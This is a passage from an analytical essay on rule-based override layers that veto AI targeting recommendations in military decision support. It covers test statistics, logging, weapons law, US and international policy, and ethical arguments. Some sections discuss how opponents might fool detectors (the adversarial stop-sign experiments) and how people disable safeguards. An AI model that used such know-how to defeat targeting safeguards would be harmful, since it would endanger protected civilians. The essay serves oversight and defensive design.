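They could also lower the detector's threshold. If this raised recall on the mistaken objects from 60 to 75 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 15 percent, six more ambulances would be safe, but there would be 96 more mistaken vetoes. A sensible compromise is to keep the veto for strong alarms and have weak ones trigger a request for another image.

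Testers should therefore measure recall on objects that the classifier has already misclassified. At the error rate in the example, they would need 2,500 ambulance images to collect 100 such mistakes.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers present the layer with 3,000 protected objects and it stops every strike. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

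(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000

A layer that missed 1 object in 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss, and a worse layer would have a smaller chance. The test therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

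A small test is enough to expose a poor detector. A detector that misses one object in ten has about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 trials without a miss. Showing that a detector is very good takes far more trials, and they are easy to overcount.

Only protected objects count as trials. A test with 3,000 recommendations in the same mix as the example would contain 120 protected objects, and missing none of them would support a miss rate below about 1 in 40. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 video frames show only 30 ambulances, and the detector either catches or misses a given ambulance in every frame, the test has 30 trials, and no misses would support a rate below about 1 in 10.

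A single miss in 3,000 trials weakens the result to about 1 in 630. If engineers fix the fault, the repaired layer is a new system, so they cannot strike the miss from the record and count the 2,999 earlier successes as evidence for it.

Even the full result leaves some risk. If a system handles 40 protected objects a week and misses 1 in 1,000, it would miss one about every 25 weeks. A force with fifty such systems could expect about two misses a week.

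### Changed conditions, opponents and old databases

A force is unlikely to have 3,000 images of ambulances that its classifier has mistaken for trucks, so testers will have to stage or simulate many of them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that it is almost impossible to assemble data covering every aspect of a battlefield, because terrain varies and civilians come and go. They also argue that simulation cannot fully reproduce a battlefield.

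Testing is still useful under their argument, but a result covers only the conditions tested. If only 100 of the 3,000 trials took place at night, a record with no misses supports a night-time miss rate below about 3 in 100, a limit thirty times higher than the one for all the trials together. The designer can write such limits into the layer. A predicate called "WithinTestedConditions" could record the regions, seasons, cameras and hours that the tests covered, and the layer could escalate any case outside them.

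The statistics are also valid only if nobody deliberately chooses the cases, but an opponent who finds the one situation in a thousand that defeats a detector may repeat it. Testers therefore need colleagues who try to defeat the layer, although the results cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The best general defence is to use evidence from different kinds of source, because an opponent then has to deceive all of them at once.

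Database failures are harder to notice. Suppose a medical list contains 500 clinics, and 2 percent of clinics move each week. If nobody updates the list for ten weeks, about 18 percent of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or roughly 90 clinics, will have moved at least once. For each of those clinics, the layer will issue a false veto at the old address and provide no protection at the new one.

Checking a sample of entries in the list of protected sites against recent images can reveal outdated addresses, but not clinics that were never entered. To find those, testers have to start with another source, such as an aid organisation's records, and check whether the clinics in it are on the list.

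Accuracy matters most where protected and military sites are side by side. If a layer's map showed a school and a neighbouring base as a single military compound, its rule on schools would not apply there. A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and Bloomberg did not attribute the strike to a database error.

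### False vetoes and rules that people switch off

In the example with 90 percent recall, 48 of the 84 vetoes are mistaken, and a person has to clear each of those 48. At ten minutes each, that takes eight hours a week, which a staff could manage. The greater danger is that officers learn to expect vetoes to be wrong.

Suppose they begin clearing vetoes at a glance and wrongly clear a third of the 36 correct ones. Those 12 protected objects get through along with the 4 that the detector missed, for a total of 16, the same as when recall fell to 60 percent. If someone switches the rule off, all 40 get through. Neither failure comes from a fault in the software, so testing the software alone would not predict them.

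Records can reveal such problems early.

| Sign in the records | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| People clear almost every veto from one rule within seconds | The rule raises too many false alarms, or people have stopped checking |
| Vetoes fall while recommendations stay level | Someone has disabled a rule, or the detector is missing more objects |
| A detector never reports "unknown", even in fog | The software stores missing answers as "false" |
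| The medical list stays the same during weeks of heavy fighting | Nobody is updating it |
| Requests for information rise sharply after a move | The new region lies outside the tested conditions |

The second sign is easy to misread. When recall fell from 90 to 60 percent, vetoes fell from 84 to 72, and a commander who had complained about false alarms might have welcomed the drop in vetoes.

If a rule produces too many mistaken vetoes, people need a better remedy than switching it off. They could report it, and an engineer could then narrow it or add a source of evidence. If a commander must suspend a policy restriction in the meantime, the suspension should cover a named area, expire within hours and remain visible on every officer's screen.

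### What to log

Detectors' misses are among the recommendations that passed, so a log of vetoes will not contain them. The layer should keep the same record for every recommendation:

- the images and other facts, with their timestamps
- the versions of the classifier, detectors, rules and databases
- the verdict and the rules behind it
- each person's decision, with the time it took.

Auditors can then draw a random sample of the recommendations that the layer passed and check them against better evidence, such as later images from another sensor. Recommendations that nobody acted on are especially useful because the vehicle still exists and may be available to check.

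Random checks are slow to detect a decline, though. If 4 of 916 passed recommendations concern protected objects, a weekly sample of 100 will contain 0.4 of them on average. If 16 of 928 do, it will contain 1.7. One week's sample can't reliably distinguish these two rates, but after ten weeks the expected totals are about 4 and 17. Auditors can find misses sooner by also checking cases that scored just below the detector's threshold.

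Some of this record-keeping already exists in American drone programmes. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a US Air Force standard that lets different companies' software fly the same aircraft. The standard also produces simulation logs, hardware test results and flight data that reviewers can examine. In April 2026, a Northrop Grumman testbed switched among three companies' autonomy software during a three-hour flight.

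Such switching would complicate the testing of an override layer, because its recall could change even if its rules stayed the same. The 60 percent figure in the example came from an overlap between one classifier's mistakes and one detector's, and a new classifier would make different mistakes. The log would have to show which software was running, and testers would have to measure recall separately for each combination.

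The same article describes runtime monitors, which check autonomy software while it runs and keep it within tested limits. If necessary, they switch to a fallback mode or return control to a person. An override layer does a similar job for targeting, but it is harder to determine whether a van is carrying wounded people than whether an aircraft has exceeded a speed limit.

### Weapons review under Article 36

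Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts equivalent reviews under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the duty probably forms part of customary law and so binds states outside the treaty.

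If reviewers would refuse a targeting system without its override layer, the legal review has to cover the layer's weaknesses. Reviewers need to know the layer's miss rate, the conditions it was tested under, who can disable a rule and what happens when a detector fails. The list of rules does not include this information.

A system can also pass review and still contribute to unlawful strikes. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli system for generating targets, could in principle meet the formal criteria of Article 36. They see a greater difficulty in how forces use such systems, because a very large number of proposed targets changes the speed of the whole process. Reviewers could approve a system with limits, such as a maximum number of recommendations per officer per day. A force that exceeded those limits would be using an unapproved system.

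According to Assaad and Dorsey, a single review before deployment is inadequate for AI software for three reasons. Developers may have built the software for civilian purposes very different from its military use. Learning models can change after deployment. Users can also give a system a new function. Project Maven, a US programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting.

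An override layer can suffer from all three, and the change in the models is the hardest to notice. Retraining the emblem detector changes how the medical rule works in practice, even though the rule's text stays the same.

Rules of engagement may change every day, so lawyers can't conduct a full review of every change. The one-way property offers a reasonable way to divide the work:

| Change | Suitable check |
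|---|---|
| Someone adds a restriction | Advance approval, followed by a check for excessive false vetoes |
| Headquarters withdraws a policy restriction | Confirmation that the officer had the authority |
| Someone edits or removes a legal prohibition | New legal review |
| Engineers retrain the classifier or a detector | New tests of the miss rate, with the results sent to the lawyers |
| The force uses the system in a new region or for a new purpose | New tests and new legal review |

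Reviewers may also lack the information they need. The Lieber Institute article points out that many companies keep their algorithms secret, that jamming makes validation harder, and that frequent remote updates make records hard to keep current. A government could own the rules and publish them within its forces while a contractor still kept the detector secret. Lawyers could then read the rules, which are the easiest part to verify, but would have to rely on test results for the detector.

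### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target.

It is unclear whether the directive covers decision support. A "semi-autonomous" weapon system may use software to identify targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, provided the operator decides which to engage. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so it would apply to targeting software built into an armed drone but might not apply to a separate program that sends a list of targets to headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as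 a weapon system, which would close much of this gap.

Where the directive does apply, several of its requirements correspond to tests of an override layer.

| Requirement | Evidence that a builder could provide |
|---|---|
| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | Miss rates in field conditions, and the results of attempts to defeat the layer |
| Ending an engagement, or getting operator input, when the system can't keep within set limits | Tests with expired facts, lost links and unanswered requests |
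| New tests after changes, to show that critical safety features have not degraded | Repeated measurements of recall after retraining |
| Monitoring for changes in the design or the environment | Alerts based on signs of failure in the log |
| Controls and status displays that trained operators readily understand | Trials in which officers explain why a rule stopped a strike |

The directive sets no maximum miss rate, although it requires officials to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging a target. That is a fair objection to a layer that vetoes everything. But testers need a number for "acceptable" before they can plan, because showing that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials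 without a miss, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The definition of "unintended engagement" could also distort the count. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Suppose an officer approves a strike on an ambulance, believing it is a truck, and the weapon hits that vehicle. On a narrow reading, the strike was intended because the officer selected that vehicle. The test plan should state explicitly that such a strike counts as unintended, because no commander meant to attack an ambulance. Otherwise, the count may exclude the errors that the layer exists to prevent.

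Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt, as are some defensive systems supervised by an operator and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Decision support in which an officer selects each target would therefore not need this approval if it had no autonomous mode, but it would still need testing and legal review.

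If the same software were later modified to engage targets by itself, it would need senior review unless an exemption applied. An autonomous weapon that had already been approved would also need senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment changed substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the legal review, which a separate part of the directive requires.

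### The directive's pending update

These requirements may already be out of date. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the most recent update, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the new version as pending in July 2026. Anyone building a layer for US forces should check the official text before relying on the 2023 requirements.

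The memorandum could make the new version looser or stricter. It calls for faster adoption of AI and criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires rigorous testing, and says that no company should be able to materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with an override layer, because it would prevent a contractor from replacing a detector without warning.

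US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid revision. He was concerned about changes that would speed up fielding, compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His concern about testing is statistically sound, because a programme with time for only 300 independent trials instead of 3,000 can at best show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 100, however skilled its testers are.

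In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of American targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reports. The revision says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

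If software initiated strikes, the same layer would need a much lower miss rate. In the example with 60 percent recall, the layer passes 16 protected objects, but an officer who studies each case may recognise some of them. If a passed recommendation started an attack and people only monitored the overall process, they would have to notice the mistake and stop the weapon in time.

### The British debate on human target selection

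British defence officials are also considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The British proposal was still under discussion in June 2026. Other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar limits.

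The official's argument has some merit where jamming cuts the link to an operator, because a military that insists on human selection may then be unable to use the weapon. But an adversary's indifference to human control has no bearing on whether British software can recognise an ambulance. If ministers did lift the requirement, they would have to justify it with miss rates for the particular weapon, place and type of target. The case would probably be strongest for objects such as missiles in flight, which are rarely confused with anything protected, and weakest for people and ordinary vehicles.

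### The Geneva decision of November 2026

International negotiations have not produced a common standard either. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon, held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. An expert group had adopted a report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control.

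That proposal failed, and on November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Experts will develop the text over two years and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol, according to News. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

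The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while campaigners called it another delay. Both descriptions are fair, because after more than a decade of talks states have agreed for the first time to write a text, but none has promised to be bound by it. Support for a treaty is broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, and the ICRC pointed to 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

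The ICRC wants the instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. An override layer would not exempt a weapon from a ban on targeting people. It might help show that another weapon was predictable, but only if the layer's builders could demonstrate that both the detectors and the rules were predictable. Decision support could fall outside the instrument because an officer chooses each target. National weapons reviews would then remain the main legal check on it.

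## The argument for a single rule-based checkpoint, and the objections

Tests and legal reviews can establish how well an override layer works. Whether every recommendation ought to pass through one is a separate question. The case for it combines four premises that different authors defend separately:

1. Some attacks are unlawful whatever military advantage they would bring.
2. A learned model can only approximate a prohibition on such attacks.
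3. People can read and audit explicit rules.
4. One checkpoint that every recommendation must cross is easier to verify than many scattered checks.

If all four are true, a force that uses learned models for targeting has good reason to put one layer of explicit rules between those models and the officer.

### How far the premises reach

Few prohibitions are absolute, and most of those have conditions. They are absolute only in the sense that military advantage does not count against them. A hospital can lose its protection if it is used for harmful acts and a warning is ignored, but never because it is a valuable target. Proportionality does require weighing harm against military advantage. The existence of absolute prohibitions therefore supports writing rules for a short list of cases, but gives no reason to let software judge proportionality.

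The claim about learned models is sound. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that such models produce statistical inferences, so some error is unavoidable. The errors may fall in rare cases that matter most. Suppose engineers train a model on 100,000 past decisions, of which 50 involve a surrendering soldier. A model that ignored surrender could still get 99.95 percent of the decisions right. Even a model that handled all 50 correctly might have learned only that attacking a surrendering soldier is usually wrong, and nobody could tell from its parameters whether a very valuable target would change its output. A written veto prohibits the attack without exception unless someone adds one, although the facts it tests may still come from a learned detector.

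A force could not confirm beforehand that a model without written rules would deliver lawful results in situations unlike those it had tested. This weakens the possible objection that such a model would be good enough because lawful results are what commanders need. A layer that can only restrict strikes can also be added to a good model as easily as to a poor one, though it would wrongly veto some strikes.

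Omissions are easier to find in readable rules than in a trained model, because a lawyer can read the list and notice that it contains nothing about dams.

A single checkpoint mainly makes it easier to keep the rules current. If five targeting programs each carry their own copy, and each update fails to reach a given copy 2 percent of the time, there is about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that an update misses at least one copy. The drawback is that a fault in a single checkpoint affects every recommendation. So although no recommendation should be able to bypass the checkpoint, the force should keep its other safeguards.

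The argument doesn't extend to every use of force. A soldier who comes under fire on a road is not acting on a software recommendation, and none of the premises justifies making him wait for one to pass the checkpoint.

### Arkin's moral case

Ronald Arkin makes a bolder claim. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that armed robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He gives six reasons:

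- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain.
- Engineers can give it better sensors than people have.
- It can operate without fear or anger.
- It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine more information, faster.
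- In a mixed team it could report violations by anyone, and its presence might discourage them.

Holding fire under uncertainty is the reason that applies most directly to an override layer, because the layer can withhold a recommendation at no risk to itself. Better sensors and faster processing would help only by improving the information that the rules check.

Arkin's evidence about people comes from a survey that the US Army's medical service carried out among troops in Iraq in 2006.

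| Finding, as Arkin reports it | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

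About 10 percent of all respondents said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged property without need, and 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gives the same 10 percent figure. A later medical paper on the same survey, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), reports that 13 percent of soldiers admitted needless property damage alone. It also reports that 44 percent would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55 percent. Both sets of results are troubling, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

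The survey is evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but it can't show that machines would do better because it has no results for machines. Its questions covered kicks, damaged property and loyalty to comrades, which are quite different from the decision to bomb a truck.

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war in battle, even with training. Warner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They studied a 60-to-90-minute course in which leaders showed their own soldiers clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed them. They surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the course and 421 afterwards.

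| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property without need | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The two groups were different soldiers at different stages of a deployment, and some may have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Even so, a fair test would compare machines with well-trained soldiers rather than with the troops of 2006.

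Warner and colleagues also found that frequent, intense combat was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. Officers in a targeting cell are usually far from the fighting, so fear and anger probably explain fewer of their mistakes. But Arkin fears that crews who launch strikes from another continent may stop thinking of their targets as people, which he calls "numbed killing". An override layer is a reasonable precaution against this because a veto on striking ambulances, for example, applies whatever the officer feels.

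His case is weakest on crimes that result from policy. Arkin lists revenge, punishment and strategic usefulness among the reasons armed forces kill civilians, and he says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But people who think this way can still choose the targets and write the rules, as the attack on the Zaporizhzhia gas station suggests. A machine that followed their orders exactly might carry out the policy more reliably than reluctant soldiers would.

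### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make a much narrower proposal. People select the target as they do now, and the weapon carries software that looks for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender. If the software detects one that the targeting staff did not expect, the weapon abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction. They call this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it.

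They contrast MinAI with Arkin's ethical governor, which also has to reason about proportionality and rules of engagement. A system with more to interpret has more ways to make fatal errors. MinAI never proposes an attack, so it has the same one-way property as an override layer, but it operates after the officer's decision rather than before. A force could use both. The layer would catch an ambulance on a target list before the officer saw the recommendation, and MinAI in the weapon might catch one that drove up after launch.

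The word "unexpected" matters in this design because targeting staff may have established that the red cross on an ammunition store is fake. They need a way to mark that emblem as expected, or the weapon will not carry out a lawful attack. But planners could disable the protection by routinely marking every emblem near a target as expected. Surrender should never be on the list of expected signs, because nobody can rule on a surrender before it happens.

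An enemy may also try to fool the software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs to look worn, and a classifier labelled every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign. Other researchers then found that a detector, which must first locate the sign in the scene, identified the altered signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz attribute the difference to the first team's method, which included cropping the images by hand. They accept that the subject needs more research. Traffic signs are also weak evidence about emblems seen through smoke. They propose publishing the software and its training images so that other researchers could find faults, though this would also let an enemy practise fooling it.

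They argue that such weaknesses don't undermine the case for MinAI. That is true if a force uses the weapon exactly as it would have without the software, because a missed emblem then leaves civilians no worse off. But the argument fails if commanders approve riskier strikes because they expect the weapon to correct their mistakes.

### Restraint beyond the rules

Arkin judges soldiers and machines by how well they obey the law. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object that obeying the law is not enough, even if machines prove better at it than soldiers. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Soldiers and commanders spare many people they could lawfully kill, sometimes for reasons they could not explain. An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would remove that restraint.

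Their clearest example is George Orwell's account of an incident in the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was neither wounded nor surrendering, so the law did not protect him, and an override layer that encoded the law perfectly would have allowed the shot.

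Because soldiers feel hatred as well as compassion, Shany and Shereshevsky also base their case on the value of the choice itself. While a person decides, the outcome remains open, and they argue that this matters to the dignity of both the soldier who might hold fire and the person who might be spared.

An engineer could reply that a weapon need not attack everything it lawfully may. The ethical governor, for instance, allows an attack only when orders require one. Such orders can limit the amount of force, but nobody writes them with exceptions for cases like a man holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine which imitated human restraint would weaken the part of their argument that rests on the structure of the law, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice. They therefore put the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon,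 and suggest that the state make its case in the weapons review.

The legal basis for requiring human control is less certain than the moral one. No treaty rule expressly requires it, so Shany and Shereshevsky turn to the principle of humanity. In 2009, ICRC guidance used that principle to argue for a new duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but key states and commentators largely rejected the idea. Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law, particularly the right to life, but concede that states may not accept this either.

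They do not think the argument applies directly to decision support. In their view, an officer who defers to software usually defers on whether the target is lawful, and can still decide to spare it. They think this is true even if automation bias is strong, because courts hold soldiers responsible for choices they make under severe pressure.

This reply depends on the officer's formal freedom to refuse a strike, which a poorly designed screen could make worthless. An officer who sees only a label, a score and the word "pass" will not know about the trousers. Builders who take the objection seriously should show the officer the person as well as the label, and let the officer refuse a strike without giving a legal reason. They should also keep such refusals out of any count of errors. Otherwise, retraining on officers' decisions could lead the system to classify merciful refusals as errors.

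### The ICRC's call for a prohibition

Shany and Shereshevsky note that the ICRC's 2021 proposal to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people rests on ethical as well as legal grounds. If the ethical objection is that no machine should decide to kill, better rules can't resolve it, because a weapon with a flawless override layer would still be making that decision.

Shany and Shereshevsky raise a difficulty for this objection by asking how a soldier who fires at coordinates from a distant headquarters, without ever seeing the target, differs morally from the people who program and launch an autonomous weapon against a lawful target. *Robots and Respect* argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it.

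Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, oppose a complete ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that it would delay work on weapons that spare civilians, hold back research into trustworthy systems, obstruct talks on regulation and push development into secret programmes. They also doubt that anyone could enforce it, because inspectors would need deep technical access to establish whether a weapon is autonomous. The investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike faced much the same difficulty.

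Much of this does not apply to the ICRC's proposal, which is for a partial ban. Galliott and colleagues also rely on the armed forces of democratic countries to test new weapons thoroughly, but a hurried programme may not. Their argument about enforcement still applies to a partial ban, because a weapon that targets vehicles could use nearly the same software as one that targets people.

That similarity matters to builders of a decision-support layer because the proposed ban would cover their software once someone connected its output to a weapon that attacked people by itself. Builders can make that harder by requiring a named officer to decide on every human target and by providing no direct connection to a weapon.

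### When a safeguard makes deployment easier to justify

A government that can point to an override layer may find it easier to defend a targeting system, or to use one more widely. In an article summarised in Ethik und Militär (2014), Arkin cites similar risks among the ethical objections to robotic weapons: a lower threshold for going to war and "mission creep", the gradual spread of a system to new tasks. Galliott and colleagues also consider it reasonable to worry that commanders may become overconfident and use machines as scapegoats for human errors, but they see this as a reason to regulate the weapons rather than ban them.

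Simple arithmetic shows how a useful safeguard could leave civilians no safer. If a layer stops a share *c* of the recommendations against protected objects, the number that get through returns to its old level once the total number of recommendations grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *c*)

A layer that stops 90 percent loses its benefit if the number of targets grows tenfold, and one that stops 60 percent loses it if the number grows two and a half times. Software that generates targets can easily produce that much growth.

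This is an objection to judging the layer by its success rate alone. A force can answer it by capping the number of recommendations and by reporting how many protected objects the whole system endangers, as well as how many strikes the layer blocked. If the force would have deployed the same system at the same scale without the layer, the layer is a clear improvement. Officials have an interest in claiming this, so reviewers should ask for the plans from before anyone proposed the layer.

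### Machine refusal and human command

Galliott and Scholz say their weapon can "disobey a target order". Commanders have reason to dislike that, because they answer for the operation and a weapon that refuses an order at the wrong moment can get their own troops killed.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a future machine should refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, that otherwise breaches IHL or the rules of engagement, or that appears merely immoral. An override layer needs a different response to each. A breach of a legal prohibition calls for a veto, and a breach of the rules of engagement often calls for escalation. A written list of prohibitions cannot cover an order that is lawful but immoral, so officers have to recognise it themselves.

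When a weapon's software aborts a strike on a hospital, it is carrying out an instruction that people gave earlier, so "disobey" is a misleading word. Arkin explains in another essay that by "autonomy" he does not mean free will. The conflict is between the people who gave the earlier instruction and the commander who gives an order now, and armed forces already settle such conflicts through the law and the chain of command.

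The remaining disagreement is about facts. A commander who knows that a detected emblem is fake should need a record of the evidence and a second person's agreement to clear the veto. A weapon in flight may have no link through which anyone could clear it, so a mistaken refusal would stand even if the target were a launcher about to fire on a town.

The software must also never refuse an order to stop an attack, though it may refuse to continue one. Grimal and Pollard also consider whether a machine could give orders to human soldiers. An override layer doesn't need that power, since it can withhold a recommendation without telling anyone to fire.

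### Does computability theory rule out ethical weapons?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, claim to prove that no computer can always recognise the morally right action, even when one exists and all relevant information is available. If that applied to override layers, it would be a more basic problem than a faulty detector.

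In their thought experiment, a possibly malicious engineer delivers software for controlling a railway switch, with its full source code. A robot must detain her if any sequence of inputs could make the software send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The code determines which action is right, but no robot can work out the right one for every program she might have written.

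The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program A could always tell whether any program would stop on a given input. An engineer could then write a second program, A′, which takes the code of any program and uses A to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. A′ then runs forever if A's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When A′ is given its own code, A's answer is wrong either way, so A cannot exist.

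Englert and colleagues extend this to software that always finishes quickly. From any program B, they build a new one that accepts an input of length *n*, runs the first *n* steps of B, and jumps to a marked line if B has stopped by then. Each run is short, but there is an input that reaches the marked line if and only if B eventually stops. So no algorithm can always determine whether any input will make a program reach a particular line, such as one that sends the train towards the workers.

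The theorem is correct, but an override layer only has to evaluate a fixed formula on one set of recorded facts, whereas the robot had to predict the behaviour of an arbitrary program on infinitely many possible inputs. The rule "Medical ∧ ¬ProtectionLost" takes the same few steps to evaluate for any truck, and it has few enough possible inputs for a computer to test them all. Designers can also write the rules in a language without open-ended loops, so that every evaluation must end.

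The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check, which would be a sensible requirement for an override layer.

The result may matter when a rule depends on predicting consequences. Englert and colleagues imagine drones that inspect the software of self-driving convoys and may attack a convoy only if its software is malicious. No test can correctly decide a predicate such as "this program will never cause harm" for every program. A rule that depended on how an enemy's automated air defences would respond to a strike could have the same problem. Limiting the question can help, since anyone with a program's code and inputs can simulate the next minute of its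 behaviour. In war, people rarely have either, so missing information will usually prevent the prediction long before the limits of computability do. The predicate should then be marked UNKNOWN.

Englert and colleagues concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They also do not claim that a person could solve them, so the proof gives no reason to prefer human judgement. They support a ban on autonomous weapons, but the mathematics adds little to the case for one.

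### Who answers for a missing or mistaken rule

Englert and colleagues fear that a government could misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable" exception. That excuse would fail if the crime happened because the override layer lacked a rule on hospitals, since people can check a finite list of rules, although it is less clear who should have checked it.

Arkin lists assigning responsibility among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. States in the UN weapons talks have agreed on a non-binding principle that accountability must run through a responsible chain of human command. Shany and Shereshevsky leave the subject aside, but they cite proposals to hold states, commanders or developers liable, and one to create a system of "war torts", or civil claims for wartime harm. These forms of liability can overlap. A state may owe compensation for an unlawful strike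 even if no individual committed a crime, and an engineer who mistyped a distance will rarely have the knowledge or intent that criminal law usually requires.

Inside a force, each kind of fault needs a named owner before anyone uses the layer. One workable division would be:

| Fault | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The list lacks a rule that the operation needed | The legal officer who certified the list, and the commander who accepted it |
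| The logic does not match the legal norm | The lawyer and the engineer who approved the encoding |
| A policy restriction is wrong or out of date | The headquarters that issued it |
| A database entry is out of date | The office that maintains the database, and anyone who used the entry after it expired |
| A detector performs worse than its tests indicated | The contractor and the testers, or the commander who used it outside the tested conditions |
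| Someone disabled a rule | The person who disabled it, and whoever authorised that |

Fault is hardest to assign when a rule is missing, because nobody wrote it. Approving each rule separately doesn't solve this, so someone has to certify that the list as a whole is adequate for a particular operation and covers the kinds of protected people and sites in the area.

Outdated data raises a similar problem when several offices share the work. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times account of the American procedure. If targeting information from the Defense Intelligence Agency is out of date, intelligence officers are supposed to consult data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and verify the target again before a strike. The procedure works only if someone notices that the information is old. An override layer can help by giving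 every entry an expiry date and a named owner, and by blocking strikes that rely on an expired entry. But if a school was never entered separately from the base beside it, it has no expiry date of its own, and the fault lies with whoever drew the boundary or failed to check it.

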